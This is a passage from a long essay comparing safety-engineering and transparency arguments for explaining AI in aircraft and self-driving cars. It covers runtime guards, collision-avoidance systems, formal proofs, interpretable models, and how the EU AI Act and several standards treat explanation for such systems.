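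One reason they gave was commercial. Customers had learned more about AI and expected more from it, and suppliers could stand out from competitors by offering transparency, traceability and explainability. This motive fits neither the safety view nor the transparency view. Customers may want explanations for safety, on principle or to reassure the board, and they can stop paying for them.

Another reason was the prospect of standards and regulation, though interviewees disagreed about what these would require. Some expected certifiers to treat the model as a black box and test it on data that only they held. Others thought certifiers would demand that developers understand their models in depth, or would use explanation methods themselves.

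Safety was also a reason to want explanations, because interviewees thought explanation methods could help find errors and support safety audits. But they reported that safety engineers were largely unfamiliar with the methods and that no explanation could establish a safety claim by itself.

Decker and colleagues don't report how many people gave each reason, so the study can't show which one matters most. Their guiding hypotheses also anticipated some of the answers. One hypothesis was that companies need explainability to stand out from competitors, but none was about safety. Safety came up anyway, which slightly strengthens the case that industry cares about it.

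Data scientists disliked taking responsibility for models they found hard to test, and several interviewees saw explanations as a way to relieve them of some of that burden. Institutions, by contrast, want explanations to find out who is responsible.

### Who a safety process can miss

The most serious objection from the transparency view is that hazard analysis serves only people who can act, so it leaves out others with a legitimate claim and harms that don't show up in an accident rate. Pedestrians are the easiest case for the safety view to accommodate. Someone waiting at a crossing can stay on the kerb, so a broader hazard analysis could require the car to signal that it has seen them and is going to stop. But it can't justify making them share the street with the car. Porter and colleagues include informed consent among their requirements, and suggest that trustworthy regulators could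 give it on behalf of people it isn't practical to ask.

A detector can meet an overall safety target while missing one group of pedestrians far more often than others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000, and that 5% of pedestrians use wheelchairs. A detector that misses one wheelchair user in 100 and one other pedestrian in 1,900 meets the target exactly, but half of the people it misses are wheelchair users, who are 19 times as likely to be missed as other pedestrians.

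A broader hazard analysis could cover much of this by setting a separate target for each group, but it would first have to identify which groups to check. Habli and colleagues point out that legal lists of protected characteristics are often too coarse to reveal small groups that a model treats badly. They describe a method that scores how unusual each example is, because models are more likely to misclassify unusual ones, and then looks for what the most unusual ones have in common.

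Now suppose the only alternative is a detector that misses one pedestrian in 900, whoever they are. In a million encounters the two designs compare as follows:

| | Wheelchair users missed | Others missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven detector | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Even detector | 56 | 1,056 | 1,111 |

The even detector is fairer, but it misses 111 more people. Hazard analysis can produce these figures but can't determine which design is right. The people who bear the risk have a claim to know that somebody chose between the designs, and why. They need transparency about the error rates and the human decision rather than explainability, because an explanation of how the network processed a particular image would be of little use to them.

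Bereaved families and courts, by contrast, need to know why a system did what it did. Habli and colleagues cite the case of Elaine Herzberg, who was killed by an Uber self-driving car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Engineers and accident investigators needed to know why the car hadn't stopped in order to prevent another crash. Her family and the prosecutors, who eventually charged the test driver and not the company, had reason to ask the same question. Porter and colleagues warn of "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for things over which they had limited control. A court can't tell whether a driver is a moral crumple zone without learning how the machine and its makers contributed to the crash.

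A hazard analysis that covers investigators' needs would usually ensure that the records families and courts need are kept, but not that families and courts can see them. A manufacturer might find the fault behind a fatal crash, correct it in every car and tell nobody. If the correction works, the hazard is gone and the safety case is sound. The family still has no answer, and no runtime monitor or extra sensor could substitute for one. The need for an explanation remains after the hazard is removed, which suggests that something other than safety creates it. Disputes over what companies must disclose after crashes are partly about this gap between what safety requires and what families and courts need.

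A defender of the safety view could reply by counting more things as harm. Porter and colleagues already list anxiety, invasion of privacy and economic exclusion among a robo-taxi's possible hazards. The family's distress at not knowing would then be a harm, and an explanation would be the way to control it. But this reply is circular if the distress is a harm only because the family had a claim to an answer, since the safety analysis would then depend on the principle it was supposed to replace.

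Porter and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has settled how to measure such harms or how much of them is tolerable. In the landing example, analysts could put a number on the pilot's task only because they had a target for accidents. Without a comparable target for distress or exclusion, hazard analysis can list these harms but can't determine how much explanation they require.

### The BIG argument

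The engineers at York who did most to develop the safety view have also tried to accommodate the transparency view. The BIG (balanced, integrated and grounded) argument of Habli and colleagues is a template for a single safety case that covers both safety and other ethical claims. The top level is an ethics argument that Porter and colleagues developed. The second level contains arguments that each system is safe, which follow SACE, and the third contains arguments about the individual AI models.

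The ethics argument's main claim is that benefits, remaining risks and limits on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. Developers have to rule out arrangements in which a group bears risk and gets nothing in return. For instance, if pedestrians bore the risk of a robo-taxi service without benefiting from it, the developers would have to change the service. Porter and colleagues' working assumption is that nobody should deploy the service if the developers can't make that change. In this structure, a need for explanation can arise from either a hazard in the lower layers or an ethical claim at the top.

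Habli and colleagues illustrate how transparency principles can create a need for explanation with a robot that helps people dress at home and controls the curtains, heating and lights. Their list of concerns includes the user's dignity and privacy, and telling the user how the system makes decisions. If a half-dressed user asked the robot to open the curtains, it might refuse, and it should explain why even though nobody was in danger. Engineers can write rules for such situations in a formal language and use software to check whether the rules conflict.

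Porter and colleagues hold that transparency matters "just when and because" it serves justice, benefit, avoidance of harm or autonomy. A bereaved family would have to base its claim to an explanation on one of these, and none fits well. Responsibility would fit, but they leave it out because they think it needs a separate argument. Habli and colleagues want developers to document how each risk led to particular requirements, tests and data, as a basis for accountability. Such records would help a court, but they don't settle who has to answer to the family.

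Porter and colleagues want information to be sufficient, true, relevant and clear, but concede that they don't know how to establish the right amount. They leave to later work whether transparency should increase with risk, although the EU's experts had already linked the need for explanation to the severity of errors. Their robo-taxi is a hypothetical example. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that there are few practical methods for turning ethical principles into requirements, and call for case studies on real systems.

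Conflicts between principles go to a panel of specialists and affected people or their representatives. The panel repeatedly compares its judgements about the case with ethical principles and the technical and legal facts, and adjusts the design until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. It may never find such a design, because wheelchair users could reasonably object to the uneven detector, and the additional people the even one would miss could reasonably object to the even one. Two panels might also choose differently for identical cars, and a certifier who has to treat manufacturers alike would struggle to approve one and refuse the other.

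## The case that safety can be assured with little or no explanation

Before an authority approves a landing aid, it needs to know how often the aid will give wrong guidance and what will happen when it does. Both questions are about the aid's behaviour, and on the third view engineers can answer them with tests, runtime monitors, simple backup systems and formal proof, rarely having to find out why a network put a runway corner where it did. Holders of this view accept hazard analysis but expect it to lead to a better monitor far more often than to an explanation.

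### The dependability argument

Robin Bloomfield, of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby, of SRI International, were among the first to propose structured safety cases. Their *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024) gives a detailed version of the argument. It starts from the premise that engineers need to understand almost completely how a critical component behaves, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for a learned model. They would therefore build the system so that its safety depends on the model as little as possible, with simpler components guarding it.

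Bloomfield and Rushby's *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025) describes a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI". They judge that trying to make the model itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and typically provides little credible assurance. They would treat the learned parts of a self-driving car as "untrusted black boxes" and check them from outside while the car is driving.

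Bloomfield and Rushby argue in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024) that engineers have to know how a system works, how it fails and why it has the properties that safety requires, so good test results alone are not enough. But engineers can know these things about a system without knowing them about every part. The paper gives the example of nuclear plants, where engineers set limits on pressure, temperature and flow instead of sensing the core in detail.

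As historical evidence, the same paper reports that no accident to a modern aircraft has come from a failure to verify that a system met its safety requirements. The failures came earlier, when engineers missed a hazard or wrote the wrong requirement. On the Boeing 737 MAX, control software pushed the nose down in response to one faulty sensor, and two crashes killed 346 people. Engineers could read every line of that software, but they had not dealt with the hazard of a single sensor failing.

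This record supports putting effort into hazards and architecture. It is weaker evidence for doing without explanations, because people wrote all of that software and could read it. Boeing had left the nose-down function out of the pilots' manuals, so the 737 MAX also gives some support to the other two views.

### A guard for a self-driving car

For example, a car might use a neural network to propose steering and speed from camera images. The engineers would assume that the network could propose anything at any moment.

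They then define a safe region in physical terms. For example, the car must always be able to stop before it reaches the nearest obstacle ahead. A car travelling at speed v, whose brakes respond after time t and then slow it at rate a, needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is about 43 metres. The guard is a short conventional program that repeats this calculation many times a second and compares the result with the distance d to the obstacle. As long as d is larger, the network drives. Otherwise the guard switches control to a backup program that only brakes.

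The guard works without an explanation of the network's output. It stops the car in the same way whether the network misclassified a white lorry as sky or a memory chip failed. The engineers can then place modest trust in the network and do their most rigorous work on the guard, the switch and the backup, which are small enough to verify by conventional methods.

The design only works if a safe action exists. A car can brake, and a pilot can break off an approach, but no simple program can safely take over from a surgical robot halfway through an operation. The design also requires checking a solution to be easier than finding one. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that conventional software can check some solutions that only AI can produce. For instance, finding a good delivery schedule may take AI, but an ordinary program can confirm that no driver exceeds the legal hours.

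### Why the guard should be simple

The problem with the earlier landing calculation was that a monitor and a pilot might miss the same errors. In 2012 Rushby and Bev Littlewood, a specialist in software reliability, published a way to avoid this problem when the monitor is simple enough to be perfect.

Let p be the probability that the network proposes something unsafe on a given occasion, and q the probability that the guard contains any fault that could ever let an unsafe action through. If the guard has no such fault, it catches everything. If it has one, assume the worst, which is that it misses every unsafe action. Then

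risk ≤ p × q

The engineers don't have to show that the guard catches difficult errors as well as easy ones, because q is the probability they assign to the guard having any fault at all. If the network is unsafe once in 10,000 occasions and the target is one in ten million, they have to be 99.9% confident that the guard is faultless. That confidence is hard to justify for any program, but it is conceivable for a short one. However, the estimates of p and q must not rest on a shared mistake. A guard that perfectly implements the wrong requirement also counts as faulty, and the 737 MAX shows how that can happen.

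### When the guard has to see

The guard's weak point is its measurement of the distance d. Radar can measure distance without machine learning, but it is poor at distinguishing a stalled car from a metal sign above the road, and a guard that braked hard for every sign would cause accidents. Telling the two apart usually takes a learned model, and Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, hold that nobody can assure that such a model represents the world accurately.

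A learned guard almost certainly has faults, so q is practically 1 and the formula shows no benefit from adding the guard. The engineers then have to go back to measuring how often the guard and the network fail together. If both were trained on similar images, they might well fail in the same conditions, such as fog.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that external guards are not enough where a guard has to perceive its surroundings, and that engineers must then also build some confidence in the learned parts. They suggest reducing the trust these parts need by using different kinds of sensor and model, adding layers of defence, dividing the operating conditions into narrow slices, and using explanations. Including explanations makes it harder to cite them as opponents of explanation. An explanation could give a simpler component something to check. If a model reported a lorry and marked its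 outline, a conventional program could test whether the radar shows an object of that size in the same place. The recipient would then be another program, so the usual definition of explainability, which assumes a human recipient, wouldn't cover this use.

Bloomfield and Rushby also call for AI-based checkers that are demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor. But demonstrating this presumably requires the kind of testing whose limits made a checker necessary.

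The landing aid is easier to guard with conventional software than the car is. A conventional program could check the aid's guidance against a position from satellite navigation and a runway database, although a wrong entry in that database could mislead both the aid and the check. At large airports, the program could instead use the radio beams that already guide airliners down. But airports with such beams have less need of a camera, and more generally a learned system tends to be less needed where a conventional guard is available.

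### Commands without reasons

TCAS, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system already carried on airliners, gives crews orders without explaining them. It queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will come closest. It usually warns the crew about the traffic first. If the danger grows, it orders a vertical manoeuvre, such as "Climb, climb", roughly 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. Pilots should respond within five seconds, or within two and a half if the order changes. A display shows where the other aircraft is and which vertical speeds to avoid, but not why TCAS selected a climb rather than a descent.

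Training, testing and standardisation provide much of the assurance that giving reasons might otherwise provide. Pilots learn in advance how TCAS works and what its limits are, and they practise the manoeuvres in simulators. Developers test the logic on very large numbers of simulated encounters. Manufacturers build to a common standard, so two aircraft can coordinate their orders and one climbs while the other descends. Crews get a general explanation in a classroom, long before the encounter.

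Standardisation matters most when the crew has a competing instruction. In July 2002, above Überlingen in southern Germany, a controller told the crew of a Russian airliner to descend. Seconds later, TCAS ordered them to climb and the crew of an approaching cargo jet to descend. The Russian crew obeyed the controller, the cargo crew obeyed TCAS, and the collision killed all 71 people aboard the two aircraft. Perhaps the Russian crew would have climbed if TCAS had also indicated that the other aircraft was descending. The authorities instead made clear that a TCAS order overrides a controller's.

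A clear rule doesn't guarantee obedience, however. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported how American pilots had responded to a sample of orders to climb. Only 13% of the responses were as prompt and strong as the designers had assumed, and 24% were in the opposite direction. Some of those pilots had probably seen the other aircraft and decided they knew better. An explanation might have persuaded some of them, if they could have understood it within five seconds.

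The successor to TCAS, ACAS X, relies even less on logic that people can read. People wrote the rules that TCAS follows. For ACAS X, the same laboratory wrote a probabilistic model of how aircraft move and a list of costs, with a very high cost for a collision and a small one for an unnecessary alert. A computer then calculated the expected cost Q of every possible order a in every situation s:

Q(s, a) = c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

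Here c is the immediate cost, P is the probability that situation s′ comes next, and the last term is the cost of the best order a′ from there. The computer stored the results in a large table, and in flight the system looks up the order with the lowest cost. No engineer decided which encounters call for a climb, but the standards body RTCA still published a standard for the airliner version in 2018.

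ACAS X is a good precedent for approving a system that gives its users no reasons, but a poor one for approving neural networks. Its table contains nothing learned from examples, its inputs are distances and speeds instead of camera images, and reviewers can look up any entry and read the costs behind it. ACAS X therefore avoids the problem that defeats the car's guard.

### How far proof reaches

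A formal proof shows that a program has a stated property for every permitted input, whereas tests can only sample the inputs. A computer can check each step of the proof. For a guard, a proof is a direct way to lower q, but until recently experts needed years to produce one for a realistic program.

AI has changed that. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs cover 239 entry points, which testers normally use to feed unusual inputs to a library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that the programs exit normally, without a crash or memory error, for inputs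 under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment.

A week later, the security firm Zellic published a proof covering the entire execution of a Linux program compiled for x86, the family of chips in most PCs. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) explains that proving properties of the compiled program removes the need to trust the compiler.

All of these proofs concern conventional software, so none would help a certifier check whether a neural network had found the right runway. They strengthen the third view by making it easier to prove things about the conventional parts on which Bloomfield and Rushby want safety to depend.

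A program that never crashes can still calculate the wrong descent path. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, warn that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification, and that deciding what to prove has become the bottleneck as proofs become easier to produce. Hazard analysis therefore becomes more important as proof improves, because someone still has to decide what the guard must never allow.

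Engineers can prove some things about neural networks too. Guy Katz and colleagues did so in 2017 for 45 small networks that approximate the table of ACAS Xu, the version for drones. Each network has 300 internal units and takes five numbers as input. One property they checked was that a network should score "no action needed" within a set limit if the other aircraft is distant and much slower. They proved several such properties and found inputs that violated others, without having to interpret the networks.

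Cameras make this much harder, because engineers can state "distant and much slower" in numbers but have no formula for "a picture of a runway". They can prove that small changes to an image won't move a detected corner by more than a few pixels, but the original detection may have been wrong. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) lists "specifiability" among seven main challenges, separately from verifiability and explainability. Its working group, which included specialists from Airbus, Thales and Renault, evidently didn't expect progress on the other six to make explainability unnecessary.

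### Open environments and repairs

If proof can't cover perception, testing has to. But to show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion flight hours, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours of representative testing without a failure, or some 340,000 years. The required reliability is lower for cars, but testing still can't demonstrate it before launch. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, calculated in 2016 that a self-driving fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with the same confidence, that its death rate is no higher than that of American drivers. A significant software update could invalidate much of that evidence.

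Bloomfield and Rushby agree that such tests are inadequate, which is why they want guards. But the objection still applies wherever the guard is a learned model, and an open road contains things that nobody thought to include in either model's training data.

Rare failures are also hard to repair one at a time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two cars each fail once in 10,000 kilometres. The first always fails in the same situation. The second fails in any of 1,000 situations, each of which comes up once in ten million kilometres. Correcting the most recent failure would eliminate all of the first car's failures but only 0.1% of the second's. If engineers found that 400 of the second car's failure situations had a common cause, such as a reliance on the background of the image, they could correct 40% of the problem by fixing that cause. They would probably need some kind of explanation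 to find it, as with the charging-post detector that was responding to pedestrians.

A defender of the third view could answer that engineers can collect more images, retrain the network and test it again without knowing the cause. That often works, but the engineers then have only the new test results to judge whether retraining removed the fault or merely covered the cases in the new images. A guard can keep the car safe in the meantime, but passengers still have to put up with a car that keeps braking for no apparent reason, and the manufacturer will want to know why.

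The history of TCAS supports the reply. After Überlingen, engineers improved the logic that reverses an order when one crew manoeuvres against it. They also replaced the order "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "Level off, level off", because some crews had responded to the old wording by manoeuvring the wrong way. Both changes depended on finding out why an encounter had gone wrong. Crews can follow orders without being given reasons during an encounter partly because engineers and investigators look for those reasons afterwards.

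### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, shares the third view's low opinion of explanation methods but draws the opposite conclusion, that developers should build models people can follow in the first place. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Rudin argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model in every case would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in one case in ten, and the user can't tell which.

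The usual objection to interpretable models is that they are less accurate. Rudin replies that there is often little difference when the inputs are meaningful quantities such as age or blood pressure. She cites a model with a handful of rules about age, sex and past offences, which predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary system that American courts use. Interpretable models can even be more accurate, because they help developers notice and correct mistakes in the data. Rudin suggests a rule against deploying an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs equally well.

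Rudin's advice and the dependability argument both support making the guard and the backup simple enough to understand. They differ on the main model, which Bloomfield and Rushby would leave opaque and surround with those simpler components. Whether the main model can also be simple depends heavily on its input. A pixel means nothing by itself, so a short list of rules about pixels won't find a runway. Rudin points to image networks that compare parts of a picture with typical examples from training and identify birds almost as accurately as ordinary networks. That is encouraging, but identifying birds is far less demanding than guiding an aircraft to the ground with one serious error in ten million landings.

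The landing aid partly follows Rudin's advice, since anyone with the training can read the conventional software that calculates the guidance. Holders of the third view would have no reason to reject an interpretable network that located runways equally well. They would still want a guard, because an engineer who can follow the network's reasoning on one image can't foresee every image it will receive.

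## What general AI law and standards require of aircraft and cars

Engineers who put a guard around an opaque network would still have to check whether the law requires an explanation. In Europe, they would look first to the EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024 and made parts of the 2019 ethics guidelines binding. The Act requires several kinds of explanation, but for aircraft and cars it mostly leaves the decision to the authorities that already regulate them.

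### Four duties

The Act's most detailed requirements are for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants or assessing credit. It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that an outside body has to approve, such as many medical devices. Annex I lists the relevant product laws. Four articles on high-risk systems are relevant to explanation.

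The first concerns the deployer, the Act's term for the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital or an airline. *Article 13*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, requires a system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The instructions for use must cover the system's accuracy and the circumstances that could make it dangerous. "Where applicable", they must also describe its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Providers must therefore document any explanation feature, but this item doesn't oblige them to build one.

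The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current Act. This excludes private motorists and amateur pilots of small aircraft, who are among the likely users of Daedalean's landing aid. Even if Article 13 applied directly to cars and aircraft, these people would not be entitled, as deployers, to the information it requires.

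The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the people who oversee a system while it is running. The provider must enable them to interpret its output correctly, notice when it malfunctions, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it. Oversight is meant to reduce risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. Oversight measures must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". This is close to the York engineers' reasoning, except that Article 14 sets no deadline.

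The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems perform after sale. A log of the landing aid's inputs and outputs would help an accident investigator but would not explain why the network produced those outputs. The article specifies the minimum contents of logs only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Leaving out aircraft seems understandable, since aviation has had its own rules on flight recorders for decades.

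The European Commission's *Article 86* lets people demand "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and the main elements of a decision that a deployer based on a high-risk system's output. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC recalls campaigning for this right.

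The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to the uses listed in Annex III, and it excludes the entry on safety components of critical infrastructure, which includes the management of road traffic. A plausible reason is that somebody hurt at a junction with faulty signals wants compensation and a repair, and has no decision to contest as somebody refused a loan does.

| Article | Who receives the information | What sets how much | Main driver |
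|---|---|---|---|
| 12: logs | People who monitor or investigate the system | The system's intended purpose | Safety |
| 13: instructions | The organisation using the system | What it needs to interpret and use the output | Both |
| 14: oversight | People overseeing the system | Risk, autonomy and context | Safety |
| 86: individual decisions | The person affected | A fixed minimum: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Transparency |

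The "main driver" column is a judgement about the wording, and the legislators themselves blurred the distinction between safety and transparency. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lists a lack of transparency among the risks "inherent to AI systems", next to bias and poor robustness. A safety engineer would object that opacity injures nobody by itself and at most lets some other fault go unnoticed. But if opacity counts as a risk in its own right, a regulator can demand transparency without naming any further hazard.

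### Two sections of an annex

Annex I has two sections, and the section a product law is in determines whether the high-risk requirements apply directly. Section A includes the law on medical devices, so an AI insulin pump would have to meet them. The hospital would get the instructions under Article 13, and the nurses would get the help with oversight under Article 14.

Section B contains laws with their own well-established approval systems, including those for cars, trains and aviation. For high-risk systems in these products, Article 2(2) provides that "only Article 6(1), Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 shall apply". These cover classification, testing in real conditions, changes to other laws, transitional rules and reviews of the Act. The list omits Articles 12, 13, 14 and 86, as well as the article on fines. A car maker therefore faces no fine under the Act for using a network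 that nobody can interpret, while a company that breaches the high-risk rules for a medical device can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

Instead, the Act adds a sentence to each sector's own law saying that the high-risk requirements "shall be taken into account" when the European Commission adopts certain rules about AI safety components. Those requirements include Articles 12, 13 and 14 but not Article 86, which is in a different chapter. The added sentence can therefore bring the demand for explanations that help people oversee a system into aviation and vehicle law, but not affected people's right to an explanation.

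"Taken into account" is also a weak instruction. The Commission has to consider Article 13, but could conclude that a different safeguard suits aircraft better. The 2026 amendments gave the Commission a stronger instruction for machinery, such as industrial robots. They moved machinery from Section A to Section B because the two sets of rules might overlap, but they also ordered the Commission to write new health and safety requirements for AI in machinery. The Commission must ensure that the relevant high-risk requirements "are reflected" there and that the new requirements apply by 2 August 2028. There is no such order or deadline for aircraft and cars, perhaps because authorities approve their designs before sale, while manufacturers can assess many machines themselves.

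Another amendment comes close to the substitution test of whether a manufacturer could offer something other than an explanation. The Commission can now limit requirements such as Article 13 for Section A products where the product's own law gives equivalent or higher protection. Transparency would be one safety measure among several if a runtime monitor could count as equivalent protection, but it would keep a separate status if only another duty to inform people could count. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which requirements it will limit and for which systems.

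### The landing aid's route

The Act's effect on the landing aid depends first on whether the aid is a safety component. The amended definition covers components meant to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, and components whose failure endangers people or property. The amendments exclude systems that serve only convenience, user assistance or performance in ways unrelated to safety, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer couldn't avoid the rules by marketing the landing aid as a convenience, since wrong guidance near the ground can contribute to a crash. So a very simple hazard analysis determines whether the transparency requirements are relevant.

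The second question is whether the aid is high-risk. The aviation entry in Section B is oddly drafted, because it covers aviation law only as it concerns unmanned aircraft and their equipment. Read literally, it means a landing aid in an aircraft with a pilot isn't high-risk under the product rules. Articles 12 to 14 then don't apply to the aid directly, even without Article 2(2).

Article 108, which adds the "taken into account" sentence to the EU's basic aviation regulation, avoids this problem because it refers to safety components rather than high-risk systems. The Commission must therefore consider the high-risk requirements when it writes airworthiness rules that cover the landing aid, whether or not a pilot is on board. EASA presents its 2025 proposal, NPA 2025-07, as a response to those requirements in the areas Article 108 identifies.

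If the final rules require an explanation for the pilot, EASA can refuse to certify an aid that doesn't provide one. That requirement would be legally binding, but it would come from aviation law.

The 2026 amendments add the same sentence to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, extending it to rules on pilots, air operations, aerodromes and air traffic controllers. The European Union calls this a "technical correction" and says it must not interfere with aviation's existing authorities and approval procedures. The change could still affect explanation, because the duty now covers rules on pilots and the Commission could meet part of Article 14 through classroom training, as with TCAS, without adding anything to the display.

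### The pedestrian detector's route

A robo-taxi's pedestrian detector is a safety component, and cars need approval from a national authority before sale, under laws listed in Section B. The detector is therefore high-risk, but Article 2(2) exempts it from nearly all the requirements for high-risk systems.

The "taken into account" sentence appears in two vehicle laws. The European Commission's *Article 107* adds it to the general regulation on vehicle approval, and *Article 109* adds it to the article on automated vehicles in a 2019 regulation on vehicle safety. The 2019 article already called for technical rules on event recorders and on systems that give safety information to other road users. EU vehicle law therefore addressed the needs of accident investigators and, to some extent, pedestrians five years before the AI Act.

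The Act could add a requirement to disclose uneven performance. Article 13 requires, where appropriate, information about how well a system performs for the specific groups "on which the system is intended to be used". If vehicle regulators adopted this rule and read it as covering pedestrians, a robo-taxi company would have to be told if its detector missed wheelchair users far more often than other pedestrians. This information would go only to the company, as the deployer, and not to wheelchair users.

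Any such change depends on the Commission writing new rules. It first adopted its detailed requirements for fully automated vehicles in 2022, before the sentence existed, and the sentence doesn't oblige it to revise them. Much of the technical detail for cars comes from other sources anyway, including UN vehicle rules and the industry standard ISO/PAS 8800.

Article 2(2) excludes the safety components of cars approved under the Section B laws from the high-risk obligations. Specialists describe this inconsistently. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, published by ERTICO, a European partnership on intelligent transport, gives vehicle safety components as an example of what those obligations will cover from August 2028.

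A separate article of the Act requires providers to tell people that they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* confirms that the 2026 amendments left this duty in place for new systems from 2 August 2026. The duty covers a car's voice assistant, which is not normally a safety component, but oddly not the network that steers the car. That network does not converse with anyone, and Article 2(2) would exempt it even if it did. An air taxi passenger may similarly have a right under the Act to know that the booking agent is AI, but not that AI is flying the aircraft.

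### Dates and missing standards

The European Commission proposed the 2026 amendments on 19 November 2025 in its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025). It would have made the start of the high-risk rules depend on whether standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. The adopted regulation, dated 8 July 2026, has been in force since 27 July.

| Provision | Applies from |
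|---|---|
| Sentences in aviation and vehicle law | 27 July 2026 |
| Duty to disclose that a person is interacting with AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk requirements for Annex III uses | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk requirements for Section A products | 2 August 2028 |

The legislators did not postpone Article 86, but it can hardly work in practice before December 2027, when the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk start to apply.

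Aviation and vehicle regulators now have to take account of requirements that no product will have to meet directly for another two years or so. They also have little guidance on what "sufficiently transparent" means. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply with the matching requirement. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the EU then lists them officially. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

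### What the international standards ask

Other standards on transparency and functional safety already exist, but they are voluntary, and following them creates no presumption of compliance with the Act. They matter because a regulator or customer can adopt them, and because they show how engineers turn a vague demand into specific requirements.

IEEE 7001, a standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021, makes transparency measurable by defining levels from 0 (no transparency) to 5 for each of five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, a low level requires documentation, a middle level requires a brief explanation on request of what the system has just done, and the highest requires continuous explanation adapted to the user. Whoever specifies the system chooses the levels. Unlike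 hazard analysis, IEEE 7001 always requires the developer to consider bystanders, even if they can do nothing to prevent an accident.

A higher level isn't necessarily safer, however. TCAS would get a modest score for the explanations it gives users, and adding more explanation could delay the crew's response. A safety engineer could still use the scale, but would have to use the hazard analysis to decide which level is right for each group.

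ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, is closer to a guide to explanation methods. It starts with people's different reasons for wanting an explanation and describes methods that might serve each purpose during a system's development and use. How much explanation is enough depends on the recipient's purpose. That purpose can be to address a hazard or to contest a decision, so the document is compatible with both the safety view and the transparency view. It doesn't set a minimum level of explanation that a certifier could apply to a landing aid.

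ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, covers AI in functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with control systems that must work correctly to prevent harm. The field's general standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by how much they have to reduce risk. TR 5469 first classifies AI by whether it carries out a safety function, helps engineers develop one, influences one indirectly, or is separated well enough that it can't affect one. It then classifies the technology by whether existing safety standards can cover it, and treats the degree of transparency and explainability as one of several properties to consider.

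Under TR 5469, explanations are mainly for engineers and assessors. The amount of explanation they need depends on the AI's role and the risk, so a good guard can reduce it, much as Bloomfield and Rushby would want. TR 5469 is a technical report, so it contains no requirements. Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples.

| Standard | Who receives the explanation | What sets its level |
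|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001 | Users, the public, certifiers, investigators and lawyers | The choice of whoever specifies the system, on a scale from 0 to 5 |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Anyone with a purpose for it | The recipient's objective |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 and TS 22440 | Mainly engineers and assessors | The AI's role in the safety function and the risk |

British guidance on the same subject gives explanation an even smaller role. *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), organises the case for a system around ten "pillars", which include hazard analysis, data, algorithmic behaviour and human factors, but not explainability. The guidance does call for the system's behaviour to be "understood to the level that there is confidence in the system output", but engineers could reach that level through testing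 and monitoring, without following the network's reasoning. The IET expects developers to need new safety arguments for AI. These could include explanations, but the guidance doesn't require them.

### The United States

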